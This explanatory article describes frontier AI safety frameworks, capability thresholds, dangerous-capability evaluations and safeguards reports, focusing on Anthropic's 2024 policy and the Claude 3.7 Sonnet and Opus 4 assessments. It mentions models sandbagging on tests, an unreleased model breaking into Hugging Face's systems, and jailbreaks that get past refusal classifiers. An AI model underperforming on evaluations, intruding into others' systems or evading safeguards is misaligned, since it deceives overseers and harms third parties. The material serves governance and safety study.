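# Separate capability reports and safeguards reports in frontier AI safety frameworks

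## Capability thresholds, safeguards and the frameworks that connect them

Companies that build the most capable AI models need to assess how much harm each new model could do if misused and whether their protections would work. In October 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began to address these questions in separate documents, a Capability Report on the model's dangerous abilities and a Safeguards Report on the protections. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted the same pair in April 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also treats the questions separately, but it addresses the second with a risk assessment and a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic replaced its two reports with a single Risk Report in February 2026.

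Capability reports and safeguards reports are part of a frontier safety framework, a policy in which a company explains how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it must do when they reach specified levels of ability. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, though it lets them choose the thresholds.

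### If-then commitments

A framework of this kind is largely a list of conditional promises. If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain protections in place before releasing the model or, in the worst cases, before developing it further. Anthropic (2026), in the post that announced the third version of its policy, described its original approach as conditional, or "if-then", commitments. This approach is attractive because nobody has to predict when a model will become dangerous. The company decides on its response early, when the promise requires little of it, and later testing determines whether it must act.

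The "if" is a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the company must have stronger protections. All three companies have some form of threshold for helping a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets it at significantly helping people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level when it gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the novice could manage with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The relevant one, as METR quotes it, covers help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale",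 compared with a baseline without generative AI.

The thresholds are worded similarly but differ in meaning. OpenAI's covers creating a threat, and Anthropic's also covers using it. Google DeepMind's covers expected harm, which depends on what the model knows, how many people would try to cause harm and how often they would succeed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both measure a model's help against a world without modern chatbots, so the help already available from rival models does not reduce a new model's measured contribution. Anthropic's wording includes no baseline. Two companies could therefore test the same model, get the same scores and reach different conclusions.

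Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic applies the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Standard, a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. OpenAI must have security controls that meet its High standard during development, and safeguards against misuse that meet the same standard before it releases the model outside the company. The level above High is called Critical. In biology, a model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat without human help once connected to the right equipment. In April 2025, OpenAI had no standard of protection for that level, and its rule was to halt further development until it had one.

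OpenAI first applied the Critical rule in 2026, in cybersecurity. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also stopped a significant number of Astra workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, while other Astra training continued under the new controls. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports OpenAI's conclusion that the model did meet the threshold.

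The threshold was not the only reason for the pause. Shortly before, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited both events as its reasons. The episode also shows how much discretion "halt further development" leaves, since OpenAI itself decided which work had to stop and what would allow it to restart.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic has gone further in loosening its commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable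 of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. The 2026 version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. So far this makes little practical difference for the biological threshold, because Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

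### Testing for a threshold

Evaluations test whether a model is close to a threshold. Testers cannot run the decisive experiment, in which a novice builds a weapon, so they measure proxies for it. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical information at five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, using material from domain experts on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. According to METR, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks in automating how a pathogen is acquired, and a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench.

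A model that fails such tests, which are easier than the real task, very probably cannot do the real task, but passing does not show that it can, because the tests may leave out something the task requires. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for California and EU law, that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold but that a pass does not establish that the model has reached it. The company has therefore treated some models as over a threshold only because it could not rule the threshold out.

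A low score on a capability test is meaningful only if the testers tried hard to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that refused every question about pathogens would score zero on a biology test but might still have the knowledge, which an attacker could reach by getting around the refusals. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If the company plans to release a model for anyone to download, the testers should also train it further on the dangerous subject, as outsiders could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because elicitation techniques keep improving after the test.

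Some models might also perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach is to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

### Safeguards and the risk that remains

Safeguards are measures that stop a model's abilities from causing harm. Deployment safeguards limit what people can get from a model that the company runs. For the biological threshold, Anthropic relies on classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Security controls protect the weights, the numbers from training that make up the model. Anyone who stole them could run the model on other machines without the classifiers and train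 it to stop refusing requests.

How much protection a company needs against theft and against jailbreaks depends on the threat. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with the skill and access to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, is more likely to cause this than a theft. This argument concerns only likelihood. A thief who published the weights would give just as many people the same unguarded model, and the company could not patch it as it can patch a jailbreak.

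Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. A model well over the biological threshold can still carry little residual risk if hardly any would-be attackers could get past its safeguards. It may carry less than a much weaker model that has none. Judging whether a release is safe therefore requires evidence about the safeguards and some idea of what the model could do without them. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves the acceptable level of risk to judgement.

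A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It links each piece of evidence to that claim, so a reviewer can challenge a particular step instead of doubting the whole argument. Google DeepMind uses safety cases and calls them by that name. Anthropic described the assessment procedures it adopted in October 2024 as "inspired by safety case methodologies".

The public usually sees a system card, which a company issues with a model to describe its tests and safety measures, rather than either report in full. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each category and its reasons for a major release. For a model above the High threshold, it also commits to publishing some account of the safeguards, though it may summarise or redact all of this. Anthropic also issues system cards with its models, and publishes its Risk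 Reports separately, every three to six months.

### Who decides

Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any development or release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only when a major reason for going ahead is marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' systems pose anyway.

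OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports and assesses the residual risk. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group may recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation or call for stronger protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body makes the decision.

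Ordinarily, the company that gathers the evidence also judges it and profits from releasing the model. Outside experts can test models and comment on the reports, and Anthropic commits to external review of some Risk Reports, but the reviewers have no vote in the company's decision.

### Versions of the frameworks

The companies revise their frameworks often, so a report on a model makes sense only alongside the framework version in force at the time. The main versions up to July 2026 appear below. The dates come from Anthropic's (2026) and Google DeepMind's public lists, the policies themselves and, for OpenAI's first version, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

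| Company | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Beta | December 2023 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |

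Anthropic also issued five smaller revisions between the versions in the table. Even the biological threshold has changed. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in version 2.2, of May 2025, but in version 3.4 it covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. According to AGORA's policy database entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version already limited deployment by level of risk and created the SAG. The second version kept the High and Critical levels but dropped low and medium, which the company had not used in its work. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, exists alongside the Preparedness Framework. It repeats the definition of help to a novice almost word for word but sets a much lower threshold for a severe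 outcome. The new threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, in the Preparedness Framework.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, eleven days after it had determined that Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI's *Safety* news page showed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

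## The Capability Report in Anthropic's October 2024 policy

In its first policy, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic planned to choose tests in advance and fix the scores at which it would have to act. In October 2024 it replaced this plan with the Capability Report, a written argument that a model was still far enough below each threshold. The company could base the argument on whatever tests it thought best.

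### The 2023 rules

Anthropic called its 2023 tests "warning signs" because it meant them to trigger slightly below the level of ability it feared. It aimed for a 6x buffer between the trigger point and that level, measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that would produce a given improvement if training methods stayed the same. It also promised to test after every 4x increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools. A model that just avoided triggering a test could therefore gain 4x in effective compute before the next round and still be 1.5x below the feared level.

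The rules were most specific about autonomy, a model's ability to act and spread without human help. An appendix listed five tasks, each of which would take an expert about two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm that would spread to machines with almost no defenses. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, meaning three of the five. But Anthropic described the five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. It listed no tests for biological weapons because it was still developing those tests with outside experts.

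If a test triggered before the stronger protections were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse how dangerous the model was. If it concluded that the test had been too conservative, it had to write new tests and amend the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming training. If the model was close to having the dangerous capability, Anthropic had to put the protections in place before resuming. If the model already had the capability, Anthropic had to restrict access to the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

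### Why Anthropic changed them

In the 2024 policy, Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping prespecified tests. Tests fixed in advance could miss new risks, or could trigger well below the level that worried the company. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic abandoned the 6x buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to establish how large the buffer should be. It lengthened the three-month interval to six months because the frequent rounds had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

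Anthropic had also broken some of its own rules. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that a review of the first year found the company had finished one set of tests three days late and had replaced placeholder tests without clear rules for recording the change. In some tests, it had left out standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, that might have raised the scores slightly. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

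The late tests and the replaced placeholders support the case for flexibility, but the weak elicitation does not. It means that Anthropic may have underestimated its models' capabilities, which looser rules would not prevent.

The same revision changed the thresholds. The old autonomy threshold became a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Reaching it no longer triggered stronger protections automatically, but Anthropic had to test further and aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then. A model crossed the new, higher threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by speeding up AI progress so much that two years of gains would arrive in one. Anthropic put the normal rate at about 35x a year in effective compute, so this meant a gain of roughly 1,000x in a year.

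For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic's 2024 policy used as its baseline what attackers could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic compared this with what they could achieve with full access to the model. It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic conceded that this comparison was hard to make in practice.

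### From the first check to the decision

Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in full. A model met this standard if it showed an improvement of 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky subjects, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted the latter in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

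In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Post-training enhancements are ways of improving a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts or scaffolds. "Widely accessible" meant available to a group with moderate resources. Anthropic wanted a safety margin in case someone modified the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, or stole it and improved it, in the months after testing.

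The assessment had to meet four criteria. One of them, threat model mapping, required Anthropic to identify the most likely and most consequential routes to harm, including who might attempt them, what those actors would need from the model and what damage they could do. Anthropic also had to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any route that carried substantial risk. Outsiders would find it hard to check this case, especially as Anthropic kept its detailed list of worrying weapons capabilities confidential.

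Anthropic had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to explain the results, check that a low score reflected the model's ability and not a flaw in the test, and consider any findings it had from outside testers. One critic doubted that Anthropic could explain the results, because researchers mostly cannot yet explain why a model performs as it does on a given test.

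The elicitation criterion required Anthropic to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with the resources of a realistic attacker. Anthropic had to test versions without safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

The last criterion, forecasting, partly replaced the old buffer. A model might be safely below a threshold when tested but cross it before the next round, so Anthropic had to estimate how much the model's results would improve with further training and elicitation in the meantime. These estimates were informal, and the policy did not specify what probability of crossing a threshold would count against a model. Anthropic hoped to improve the forecasts enough to rely on them for judgements about risk, which suggests that it could not yet do so in 2024.

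Anthropic aimed to finish the testing and make its decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. It then wrote the Capability Report, in which it set out its findings, argued that the model was far enough from the thresholds and made recommendations about deployment. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, at the time Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. They decided whether the argument succeeded and settled any questions about deployment.

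Anthropic also sought comments from internal teams and outside experts, mainly to improve its future methods. On high-stakes issues, the two officers would "likely" ask for comments before deciding. Before deploying the model, they had to send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither body had to approve the decision. If a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x increase until ASL-3 protections were in place.

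### The burden of proof

Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold for dangerous capabilities. If it could not, it had to strengthen its protections as though the model had crossed the threshold, even if it had not found the model dangerous. Anthropic expected there might be a long period in which it could not show that a model was close to a threshold but could not rule it out either. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while still evaluating whether the model needed them.

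The Capability Report was an improvement on the 2023 rules, which let training continue unless a test triggered. A poor test that never triggered would therefore have let a dangerous model through. Under the 2024 policy, a poor test weakened Anthropic's case, and a weak case was supposed to lead to stronger protections.

If the case failed, Anthropic had to upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards and, in parallel, run a follow-up capability assessment. The follow-up used the same criteria and kind of report but compared the model with the thresholds for ASL-4, the next level of protection, to check whether ASL-3 safeguards were enough. Every fully assessed model, however capable, therefore needed a successful argument that it was below some threshold before release. Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 thresholds in October 2024, so it would have had to write them before releasing a model under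 ASL-3.

The policy was much less clear about how strong the proof had to be. Anthropic asked for a "compelling" case, "strong evidence" and a model "sufficiently" far below the threshold, but did not define any of these terms numerically. The two officers who decided whether to release a model also decided whether the report had met the standard.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after judging it below every ASL-3 threshold. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote the Capability Report, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised it. The first results were complicated, so the two teams went through several rounds of revision before the officers decided.

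The teams tested six versions of the model from different stages of training, including two "helpful-only" versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In the internal report, they gave the highest score any version achieved on each test. These are the main tests for which Anthropic published both a numerical level and a result:

| Test | Level Anthropic set | Result |
|---|---|---|
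| Plans for acquiring a biological weapon, average score with the model's help | 80% indicates ASL-3 | 50% and 57% in two groups |
| The same plans, improvement over people without the model | Up to 2.8x is acceptable; 5x or more is a significant added risk | About 2.1x |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 69.7% |
| Bioweapons questions on which the model matches or beats experts | More than 80% (27 of 33) | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
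| Hard software problems | More than 50% of 42 problems | 23% |
| Removing near-duplicate entries from data | 20% of trials succeed | 4 of 30 trials (13%) |

In the weapons-planning test, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Outside participants from the company Sepal scored an average of 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's staff averaged 27% without it and 57% with it. One staff member scored 91%, but Anthropic reported that no participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

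Anthropic took scores below 50% as a sign that several key steps were wrong. The assisted groups no longer scored that low, but they were still well below 80%. The 2.1x improvement is harder to interpret. Anthropic had worked out its 2.8x and 5x levels for a more realistic trial, in which people would also need materials, equipment and hands-on skill. In this trial, people without the model already scored about 25%, so even perfect plans would have shown only about a 4x improvement. Reaching 2.8x would have required an average assisted score of roughly 67% to 76%.

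The other biological evidence was mixed. In the virology test, an AI agent had to work through 13 subtasks that approximate the process of obtaining a virus. Its score of 69.7%, under the most conservative scoring, was too high to rule ASL-3 out and too low to rule it in. On virology questions with images, the model did better than the human baseline. Anthropic judged that models now scored too high on LAB-Bench, the public set of biology questions, for it to be informative, and stopped using it to rule out a threshold. Experts from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found that it still made errors that would have prevented success in the real world.

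Anthropic concluded from these critical errors that the model was far enough below the biological threshold. It admitted not knowing how well its test results carried over to real attacks, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge.

Anthropic's own tests also did not cover the whole threshold, which included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It ran no specific tests for chemical weapons and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI safety institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level measures and guidance.

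The case on autonomy was much stronger. The model solved fewer than a quarter of the hard software problems, less than half the level Anthropic had set. On a set of research engineering tasks, it averaged 0.24 on a scale where an expert's solution scores 1. Only its result on the data task came close to the level Anthropic had set.

Anthropic kept the model under its existing ASL-2 protections but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. It also sped up work on classifiers to detect misuse. In cybersecurity, where the 2024 policy set no threshold, the model solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones. Anthropic did not run the hardest ones because the model had done too poorly on the medium set.

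### What Anthropic published

The 2024 policy committed Anthropic to publish a summary of a Capability Report, without sensitive details, when it deployed a model. If it kept a model in-house or released it only to a limited group, it expected to share the evaluation details with a US government body instead. Most staff would see a summary with the sensitive parts removed, and a smaller group would see a nearly complete version. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

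The public account for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its system card, from which Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results for biological and other weapons. Anthropic gave the Capability Report itself to the British and American institutes and to METR for comment. The card mostly gives results for the final version of the model, whereas the internal report gave the best score from any version. Readers of the card therefore may not see the highest scores that the two officers saw.

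The weapons-planning trials are an exception, because Anthropic ran them only on earlier versions. Instead of repeating them on the final model, it checked that the model's scores on automated tests were in the same range.

### The dispute over prespecified tests

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, objected that the 2024 policy had replaced precise definitions with qualitative descriptions. Anthropic described the abilities it wanted to detect and the aims of its protections, but gave little detail about the tests and protections themselves. SaferAI thought this made the policy harder for outsiders to verify, so they had to rely more on trusting the company.

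Shortly before the change, SaferAI ranked Anthropic first among six companies. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reports that SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and gave xAI 0 out of 5. Anthropic came first again in a later round, with 35%, but its score had dropped, and no company rated better than "weak". The ratings cover how companies model threats, look for flaws and reduce risks, so the drop does not show how much the loss of prespecified tests mattered.

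Participants in the LessWrong discussion of Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) found it hard to say what Anthropic had promised. They noticed that the policy did not guarantee a full assessment every six months. Anthropic would "routinely" make preliminary checks, but it never defined the word, so a full assessment might not have begun after six months. The participants accepted that Anthropic probably meant to start by then, but complained that loose wording makes it harder to compare companies or to hold one to a clear commitment. They also disagreed about what the 2023 policy had required.

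One critic went further and argued that the trigger for stronger protections had moved from test results to the personal judgement of the chief executive, who has a strong incentive to release models. Another reader replied that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either. This reader also interpreted the new policy as allowing the chief executive only to accept or reject a case that the responsible team had already made. The critic withdrew those two points but still thought the policy had become weaker, because the 2023 version had at least aimed at conditions that depended on specific test results, such as passing half of the autonomy tasks.

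Both sides are partly right, because the 2023 policy treated the two dangers differently. Anthropic gave up a numerical trigger for autonomy, though it was based on placeholder tasks, and had no published trigger for biological weapons. The reply about the chief executive is less convincing, because the responsible team worked for the company and the policy gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the "ultimate determination" on whether the team's case succeeded.

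More importantly, the October 2024 policy weakened the procedure for setting aside a test. In 2023 Anthropic could decide that a test had been too conservative only by pausing training and amending its public policy with the board's approval. From October 2024 it could set a test aside within the Capability Report. It partly offset this by promising to describe publicly, "where possible", the results that would show that a model was no longer safe under ASL-2, and it published numerical levels for several of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tests.

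Anthropic's treatment of LAB-Bench supports both its own position and its critics'. Anthropic had set the threshold at human performance or better on all four question types it used. A fixed rule might have halted training over multiple-choice questions that are weak evidence of whether someone could build a weapon. But Anthropic itself decided to stop relying on the benchmark after seeing the scores.

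## The Safeguards Report in Anthropic's October 2024 policy

Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to write a second document, the Safeguards Report, if it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic defined this report as "attesting that the implemented safeguards meet an ASL-N Standard", where N is the level of protection. The company had to describe how it had designed the safeguards and planned to implement them, and give evidence that they would work.

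Anthropic had to write a separate Safeguards Report for each Required Safeguard, its term for a standard triggered by a capability threshold. The weapons threshold triggered both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which covers misuse, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers theft of the model's weights. A model that might have crossed that threshold therefore needed two reports. The threshold for automating AI research triggered at least the ASL-3 Security Standard.

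### Conformity and residual risk

In a Safeguards Report, Anthropic argues that its protections conform to a standard. It does not have to estimate how much risk remains. It made that judgement when it wrote the policy and chose standards that it thought would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. How much reassurance the report provides therefore depends on how good those standards are.

Checking whether a company meets its safeguards standard is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But if the standard has a gap, a company could meet it and still leave too much risk. Anthropic also made the two tasks less distinct in October 2024, when it rewrote its ASL-3 standard to specify outcomes instead of particular measures. To meet several of the new criteria, it had to show how far its safeguards reduced an attacker's chances of success, which is close to estimating residual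 risk.

### The deployment criteria

Under the Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. The standard had seven criteria. The threat modeling criterion required Anthropic to make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways someone could use the released system to cause a catastrophe, and to commit to revising that map. The defense in depth criterion required several layers of protection, each designed to catch attempts that got past the one before. A high rate of caught harmful requests could serve as evidence of this.

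Red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, was the most demanding criterion. Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from any generally available system. It measured that help against what other available tools could provide. Anthropic didn't set a number of hours or a pass mark, because the right pass mark depended on how well it could monitor the system and how fast it could fix a jailbreak. It warned that a model might be unable to pass if outsiders could download its weights or fine-tune it without supervision, since fine-tuning easily removes safeguards.

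Rapid remediation and monitoring covered the period after release. For rapid remediation, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully increased anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. It could cite fast patching, arrangements for alerting the police, and the logs it kept. For monitoring, it had to state in advance what data would show that the system was within the accepted range of risk, and review the system regularly.

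Some customers have legitimate reasons to use a model with fewer restrictions. The trusted users criterion required Anthropic to set rules for who could use such a model and to show that other controls, such as vetting and logging, gave equivalent assurance. The criterion on third-party environments required it to document how models running on a partner's systems would meet all the other requirements.

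### The security criteria

The Security Standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights. Anthropic listed the attackers this covered, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic and about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that an ASL-3 model would not make these excluded attackers meaningfully more dangerous. Its security case therefore depended partly on further capability testing to confirm this.

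One of the four criteria was threat modeling, which required Anthropic to connect likely threats to the assets they endangered, using established methods such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Another, security frameworks, required it to follow industry standards on access controls, monitoring and the software and hardware it used to build models. Anthropic expected this to require 5–10% of its employees.

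The audit criterion required Anthropic only to develop plans for audits and for reporting the findings to management. Anthropic expected these audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sampling of its controls, and attacks by well-known outside experts, but it did not have to pass an audit before releasing a model. For third-party environments, Anthropic again had to document how partners' systems would meet the standard.

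### Approval and failure

The Safeguards Report went through the same approval procedure as the Capability Report, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer making the decision. Anthropic had to revisit and re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

If the case failed, the two officers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were faster or simpler to set up. For example, Anthropic might block certain answers, use a weaker model for one subject or move the model weights to an isolated network. It promised to choose the measures that changed the least for customers while still being safe enough.

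If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. Where the problem was security, it had to delete the weights. It expected to need these steps only rarely. It also had to stop training any model at least as capable as that one until it had ASL-3 security, but it did not have to stop training if only its deployment safeguards were weak.

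Anthropic said it might lower these requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### The case for activating ASL-3

Anthropic first used the whole procedure for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after Claude 3.7 Sonnet to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives the test results for Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that the company released under ASL-2:

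| Test | Level Anthropic set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial, average score (25% without a model) | None given | 63% | 42% |
| The same trial, improvement over people without a model | Up to 2.8x is acceptable | 2.53x | 1.70x |
| Long virology task 1, over five attempts | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, over five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
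| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 stayed below the 2.8x threshold in the planning trial, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3. This was reasonable because each group had only eight to ten people and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both the assisted and unassisted averages, so the true improvement could well have been above 2.8x. Deloitte's experts found substantially more risk in some steps of acquiring a weapon. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers, and every participant in the trial made at least one critical mistake.

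On one virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had set for ruling in ASL-3. Anthropic reported that the virology results increased its concern, but it found the model's performance on dangerous bioweapons knowledge mixed and concluded only that it could not rule out ASL-3. Sonnet 4 scored in the uncertain range on both virology tasks. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 based on the model's weaker performance in the planning trial and Deloitte's finding that it was similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

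Anthropic called the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 a precaution, but its policy required them once it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's announcement, says the company may remove or adjust them if it later finds that the model is below the threshold.

Anthropic also had to rule out the need for ASL-4. In March 2025, it had added a higher weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on a test of creative biological engineering, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell clearly below the level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far from the higher threshold.

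This conclusion reopened an argument about Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Opus 4 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. By May 2025 Anthropic had published the ASL-4 thresholds, so it could test a model against them, but it had said very little about the protections ASL-4 would involve.

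### How Anthropic interpreted the Deployment Standard

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the internal report for Opus 4. Anthropic chose not to quantify the risk because there are no real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to find the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it saw its task as changing that. It rejected stricter interpretations that would have required it to block every route or stop every attempt, because it considered them out of proportion to their benefits.

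Anthropic was open about this choice, but it decided what the standard meant in the same document in which it claimed to have met it. "Significant obstacles" also seems easier to achieve than the red-teaming criterion, which required attackers to be highly unlikely to succeed consistently.

The argument depends heavily on Anthropic's assumption that non-expert attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks that leave the answers detailed and accurate. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out alone, and that it had less assurance against this. It kept the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders could not fully check the assumption.

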